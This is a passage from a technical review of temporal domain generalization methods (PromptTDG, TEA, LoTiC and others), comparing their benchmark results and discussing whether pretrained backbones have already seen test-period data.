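Most of W-Diff's accuracy does not depend on the diffusion model. On rotated digits, its mean accuracy over the future periods was 94.1%, and averaging the stored classifiers instead gave 93.8%. Removing the consistency loss lowered accuracy to 91.7%. Liu, Miller and colleagues later found that training W-Diff took 81 times the resources of ordinary training.

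### Forecasting a prompt

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of vectors. A learned prompt is an extra vector at the start of this sequence, which can change the model's output while all its weights stay fixed. Hosseini, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization*, forecast this vector:

1. Train a transformer on all past periods together, then fix its weights.
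2. Learn a separate prompt for each period.
3. Train a small second transformer to produce a prompt for each period from the prompts of earlier periods. At the same time, learn a general prompt that all periods share.
4. Generate the prompt for the next period and place it, with the general prompt, before each new input.

The table compares this method, PromptTDG, to the same transformer without prompts and to ATTEMPT, a prompt method that ignores time. It gives percentage error rates for the first three datasets and mean absolute errors for the last two.

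| Next-period test | No prompts | Prompts without time | PromptTDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons | 25.2 | 21.1 | 8.1 |
| Popularity of online news | 33.6 | 34.1 | 32.7 |
| Electricity demand | 22.5 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| House prices | 11.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Energy use of appliances | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

Prompts that ignore time provide most of the improvement on the last three datasets. Forecasting matters much more on the rotating moons, although DRAIN's error there is lower still, at 3.2%. PromptTDG's main advantage is its small size. When forecasting cryptocurrency returns, it used 94,000 parameters and had errors similar to those of a version of DRAIN with 254 million.

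Hosseini and colleagues trained their small transformer on the same past periods, so their experiments do not test a large pretrained backbone. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* later ran that test with three backbones on a harder version of the moons task. PromptTDG's errors were 25.9%, 49.8% and 23.4%, all higher than ERM's.

### Averaging models for different periods

TEA (temporal experts averaging), from Liu and colleagues, changes every parameter of the model but forecasts at most ten numbers. It trains an "expert" for each past period and then averages the experts' parameters:

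1. Train a base model θ_base on all past periods together.
2. Fine-tune it on the latest period, then continue to the one before, and so on back to the first. A penalty limits changes to important parameters.
3. Save the parameters at five points during each period's fine-tuning and average them. The result is that period's expert, θ_i.
4. Subtract θ_base from each expert and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the experts differ. Each expert then has up to ten coordinates.
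5. Forecast each coordinate at the target time with ARIMA, a standard time-series model.
6. Measure the distance d_i from each expert to the forecast point and compute

α_i = (d_max − d_i)^r / Σ_j (d_max − d_j)^r

7. Use the averaged parameters θ = Σ_i α_i θ_i as the future model.

Here r controls how strongly the average favours the nearest experts and is unrelated to the rank of an adapter. Starting all the experts from one base model matters because averaging unrelated networks can destroy what they have learned. In the earlier example, averaging two equivalent networks for |x| gave a network that always outputs zero.

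Liu and colleagues analyse the choice of weights with a formula for the expected squared error:

error ≈ (Σ_i α_i b_i)² + Σ_i α_i² v_i + Σ_{i≠j} α_i α_j c_ij

In this formula, b_i is the average error of expert i's predictions in the future period, v_i is their variance between training runs, and c_ij is the covariance between two experts. A further error grows with the distance between the experts' parameters. Recent experts probably have a smaller b_i, which favours giving them more weight, but spreading the weight evenly reduces variance.

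TEA uses its forecast only to decide how much weight to give each past period's expert. It cannot extrapolate, because a weighted average with no negative weights always lies among the experts. Suppose the experts for the turning boundary have angles of 0, 18, 36, 54 and 72 degrees, and the forecast is 90 degrees. With r = 5, the last expert gets 79% of the weight, the one before it gets 19%, and the averaged angle is 67.7 degrees. The error is 12.4% if the boundary goes on to 90 degrees and 7.6% if it turns back to 54.

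The forecast can be based on very little data. HuffPost has only four training periods, so ARIMA has just three transitions from which to estimate how each coordinate changes.

### Older methods on larger benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared TEA with older methods on seven datasets. Two of these, CLEAR-10 and CLEAR-100, contain photographs from 2007 to 2014 in 10 and 100 classes. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over all future periods. It also includes results for incremental fine-tuning from a separate comparison in which the periods arrive one at a time.

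| Dataset (training / test periods) | ERM | Incremental fine-tuning | GI | LSSAE | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook (16 / 5) | 88.5 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| Rotated digits (6 / 3) | 92.1 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 |
| FMoW (13 / 3) | 59.8 | 54.0 | 50.8* | 48.7 | 62.5 |
| CLEAR-10 (5 / 5) | 81.2 | 75.8 | 71.3* | 55.7 | 83.2 |
| CLEAR-100 (5 / 5) | 63.2 | 55.7 | 51.1* | 39.4 | 67.0 |
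| HuffPost (4 / 3) | 71.5 | 72.0 | 66.3* | – | 72.1 |
| arXiv (9 / 7) | 52.4 | 52.4 | 49.2* | – | 55.2 |

*GI without its extrapolation loss.

TEA beats the better of the two simple baselines on every dataset, by 2.0 points on average. Its margin ranges from 0.1 points on HuffPost to 3.8 on CLEAR-100. Training it takes only a third more compute than training ERM.

GI is the most accurate method on Yearbook and far behind ERM on FMoW, but only the Yearbook score tests the complete method. The extrapolation loss, which is the part of GI meant to prepare the model for future data, required too much computation for the larger networks, so the researchers left it out. The low scores show that GI is hard to scale, but they don't measure how well the full method would perform on these datasets.

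LSSAE ran in full on the image datasets, so lack of computing power does not explain its results. LSSAE has to reconstruct its inputs as well as classify them. A Yearbook photo has 1,024 pixel values, while an FMoW image has 150,528, most of which probably have little to do with how people use the land. A model that uses much of its capacity to reconstruct such detail may therefore classify less well.

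Yearbook also suits methods that emphasise recent data. Incremental fine-tuning beats ERM by 6.3 points there, which leaves GI only 1.7 points ahead. On FMoW, fine-tuning does 5.8 points worse than ERM, probably because the older images remain useful.

The datasets also differ in whether there is any change to predict. On CLEAR-10, ERM's accuracy is 80.8% in the first future period and averages 81.2% over all five, so good results there mostly reflect better general training. On FMoW, ERM's accuracy falls from 72.4% in the first test year to 49.9% in the worst. Xie and colleagues suspected in 2023 that FMoW did not represent temporal drift well. The drop suggests that the data do change, though perhaps not in a pattern that models can learn from the training years.

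TEA's ablations separate the effect of recency from that of averaging. The mean score over the seven datasets is 72.7% for ERM, 74.1% for the last period's expert, 74.6% for an equal average of all the experts, and 75.8% for full TEA. On Yearbook, the last period's expert reaches 95.4%, half a point below TEA. On CLEAR-10, averaging models without period-specific fine-tuning gives 83.1%, almost the same as TEA.

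The order of the periods matters, as shuffling them lowers accuracy from 96.0% to 95.5% on Yearbook and from 62.5% to 60.9% on FMoW. However, the ablations do not include fixed weights that favour recent periods, so it's unclear how much the ARIMA forecast adds beyond such weights.

When data arrives one period at a time, TEA keeps 10% of the old data for fine-tuning. In this setting it averages 72.5% over the seven datasets, compared with 71.8% for EvoS, 71.1% for incremental fine-tuning and 70.1% for W-Diff. EvoS stores no old examples, so part of TEA's advantage over it may come from the old data TEA keeps.

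### Forecasting a small matrix inside the adapter

LoTiC (low-rank time-varying core), the method of *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, puts a small square matrix between the two factors of the adapter:

ΔW(t) = B F_t A

The outer matrices B and A are the same in every period, and only the core F_t changes. With a rank of 8, the core has 64 entries. The main version of the method works as follows:

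1. Fix the pretrained backbone and add B, F_t and A to selected weight matrices.
2. Set F_t = exp(tV), where V is a learned 8 × 8 matrix. (The paper calls it W.)
3. Start with random values in A and zeros in B and V. Every core is then the identity matrix, and the update is zero.
4. Train B, A, V and the output layer on all past periods together, using each example's own time t.
5. For a future time s, compute F_s = exp(sV) and use the weights W_pre + B F_s A.

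This is the same kind of linear law that Koodos uses, but here the law is part of the predictor, so the prediction loss trains V directly. One V determines the core at every time. Replacing B, V and A with BM, M⁻¹VM and M⁻¹A still leaves the update unchanged, but M is the same in every period, so the replacement does not disturb the path.

As in Koodos, the eigenvalues of the matrix determine whether the path oscillates, shrinks or grows, and nothing in LoTiC prevents growth. If a component grows by 5% per period, it is about three times as large after the 22 future periods of LoTiC's Yearbook test.

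The paper's theory gives limited support for sharing B and A. One result shows that subtracting the pretrained weights does not change the dimension of the path that the best parameters follow, but this is true of any path. Another shows that separately trained adapters stay close to the subspaces they started in, but it assumes that training pushes them back whenever they leave.

The experiments are more persuasive. In the single-turn moons test, which withholds the last quarter of the turn from training, LoTiC with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an average error of 0.9%, compared with 12.7% for last-domain training, 17.3% for TEA and 21.8% for ERM. On rotated digits, LoTiC with an 86-million-parameter image backbone had an error of 8.6%, less than half that of the best baseline.

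The moons test shows that the method can run with a very large backbone, but the backbone's knowledge of language is hardly relevant to points with two coordinates. The test's constant rotation also suits the matrix exponential well.

The next table gives results on real data. The Yearbook results use two sizes of DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels. Qwen3 is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The first eight rows give error rates in percent. In the news task, the model writes the sentence that follows the opening of an article. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the real sentence's wording the model reproduces in the same order, so higher is better.

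| Task | Backbone | ERM | Incremental fine-tuning | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | DINOv2, base | 13.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Yearbook | DINOv2, large | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 6.1 |
| HuffPost | DistilBERT | 29.2 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| HuffPost | Qwen3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 27.9 |
| HuffPost | Llama 3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| arXiv | DistilBERT | 54.1 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
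| arXiv | Qwen3 | 53.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| arXiv | Llama 3 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| News (ROUGE-L) | Qwen3 | 11.4 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| News (ROUGE-L) | Llama 3 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 14.3 |

LoTiC is better than ERM in every row, and incremental fine-tuning beats LoTiC only on arXiv with Llama 3. The gains are large on Yearbook, but on HuffPost with Llama 3 the difference from ERM is only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between random seeds. The news scores improve by 14% and 16% over the best baselines but remain low. ROUGE-L also rewards common phrases and a suitable length, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model anticipated later events.

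TEA does worse than ERM on Yearbook here, although it did much better in Liu and colleagues' own tests. The two set-ups use different backbones and horizons. Liu and colleagues trained on photos up to 1993 and tested on the next 20 years, while the newer test uses photos up to 1969 for training and the next 44 years for testing. TEA can only average past experts, so it is likely to do worse over the longer horizon.

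In the Yearbook ablations, the error depended on which matrix changed over time and on how the core was generated. With the smaller DINOv2, the error was 9.3% when the core changed and was generated with a matrix exponential. Letting B or A change instead raised it to between 33% and 52%, about as bad as guessing in the worst cases. Generating the core with a recurrent network gave an error of 12.9%, and using a network that takes the time as input gave 11.5%. Incremental fine-tuning reached 11.7%, so only the matrix exponential clearly improved on it.

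LoTiC has 0.13% to 0.51% more trainable parameters than an ordinary adapter. On the moons dataset with DistilBERT, it trained 1.8 to 7.1 times faster than the methods that forecast the whole adapter, but it still took 82 seconds, compared with 10 for ERM.

### What pretraining contributes

A better backbone can reduce future error more than a temporal method does. With ERM, replacing Qwen3 with Llama 3 lowers the error by 11.4 points on HuffPost and 9.7 on arXiv. LoTiC's error is lower than ERM's by 2.8 and 4.8 points with Qwen3, but by only 0.3 and 0.9 with Llama 3.

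One possible reason is that larger models learn relations that hold for longer. Another is that the backbone has already seen text from the test period. Splitting a benchmark by date restricts only the data used for adaptation, so pretraining may still have included anything published before the backbone's release.

| Backbone and release year | Test data | Could pretraining include the test period? |
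|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet photos | FMoW, 2015–2017 | No, the photos are older |
| DistilBERT, 2019 | HuffPost, 2016–2018 | Yes |
| DistilBERT, 2019 | arXiv, up to 2022 | Only the years up to 2019 |
| DINOv2, 2023 | Yearbook, 1970–2013 | Yes, as images without labels |
| Llama 3, 2024, and Qwen3, 2025 | HuffPost, 2016–2018 | Yes |
| Llama 3, 2024, and Qwen3, 2025 | arXiv, 2017–2022 | Yes |
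| Llama 3, 2024, and Qwen3, 2025 | News, 2018–2021 | Yes |

A model's release date shows only which data it could have seen, but a model trained on a large share of the public web has probably seen news and paper titles from these years. DINOv2 could benefit on Yearbook without having seen the yearbooks themselves, because web images show far more people from recent decades than from the 1930s. Its pretraining data may therefore resemble the test period more than the training period.

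A model pretrained on data from the test period does not necessarily score well on it. Qwen3 was released six years after DistilBERT, yet ERM's error on HuffPost is higher with Qwen3 (30.7%) than with DistilBERT (29.2%). Llama 3 has a much lower error than both, which suggests that model size also matters.

All the methods in each comparison use the same backbone, so ERM and LoTiC both benefit from later pretraining data. The absolute errors may still be lower than they would be in a real forecast. The gap between methods could be wider in a real forecast, because a backbone that has already learned later word associations leaves a temporal method less to correct. But it could also be narrower, because a time-dependent adapter might learn to use later knowledge that wouldn't be available. A fair test needs a backbone whose pretraining data end before the first test year.

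Developers do not always publish that date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates it from whether a model associates each year with past or future verb forms. Across 13 models, the estimates were off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for a method based on how well a model predicts dated text. An analyst could use such an estimate to choose a backbone whose date falls a few years before the test period, but the estimate could not show whether a particular headline was in the pretraining data.

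Large-scale pretraining does not remove temporal shift either. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three large collections of web text and found that their topics, grammar and document lengths change systematically over the years. Models did steadily worse as the gap between training and test dates grew, and the decline was greater when predicting later text from earlier text than the reverse. For such data, validating on older periods, as Cai and Ye did with tabular data, could make a model look more durable than it is.

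Recent work on vision-language models mostly updates them as new data arrive. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) uses CLIP, which represents images and text in a common space, to recognise known classes and reject images of unknown ones. It keeps CLIP fixed, computes a typical pattern of class probabilities for each class in each period, and trains only two numbers that combine the resulting scores. These numbers affect which images the system rejects, but not how it classifies the rest. The method also needs labelled images from every new period, so it cannot prepare a model for future periods.
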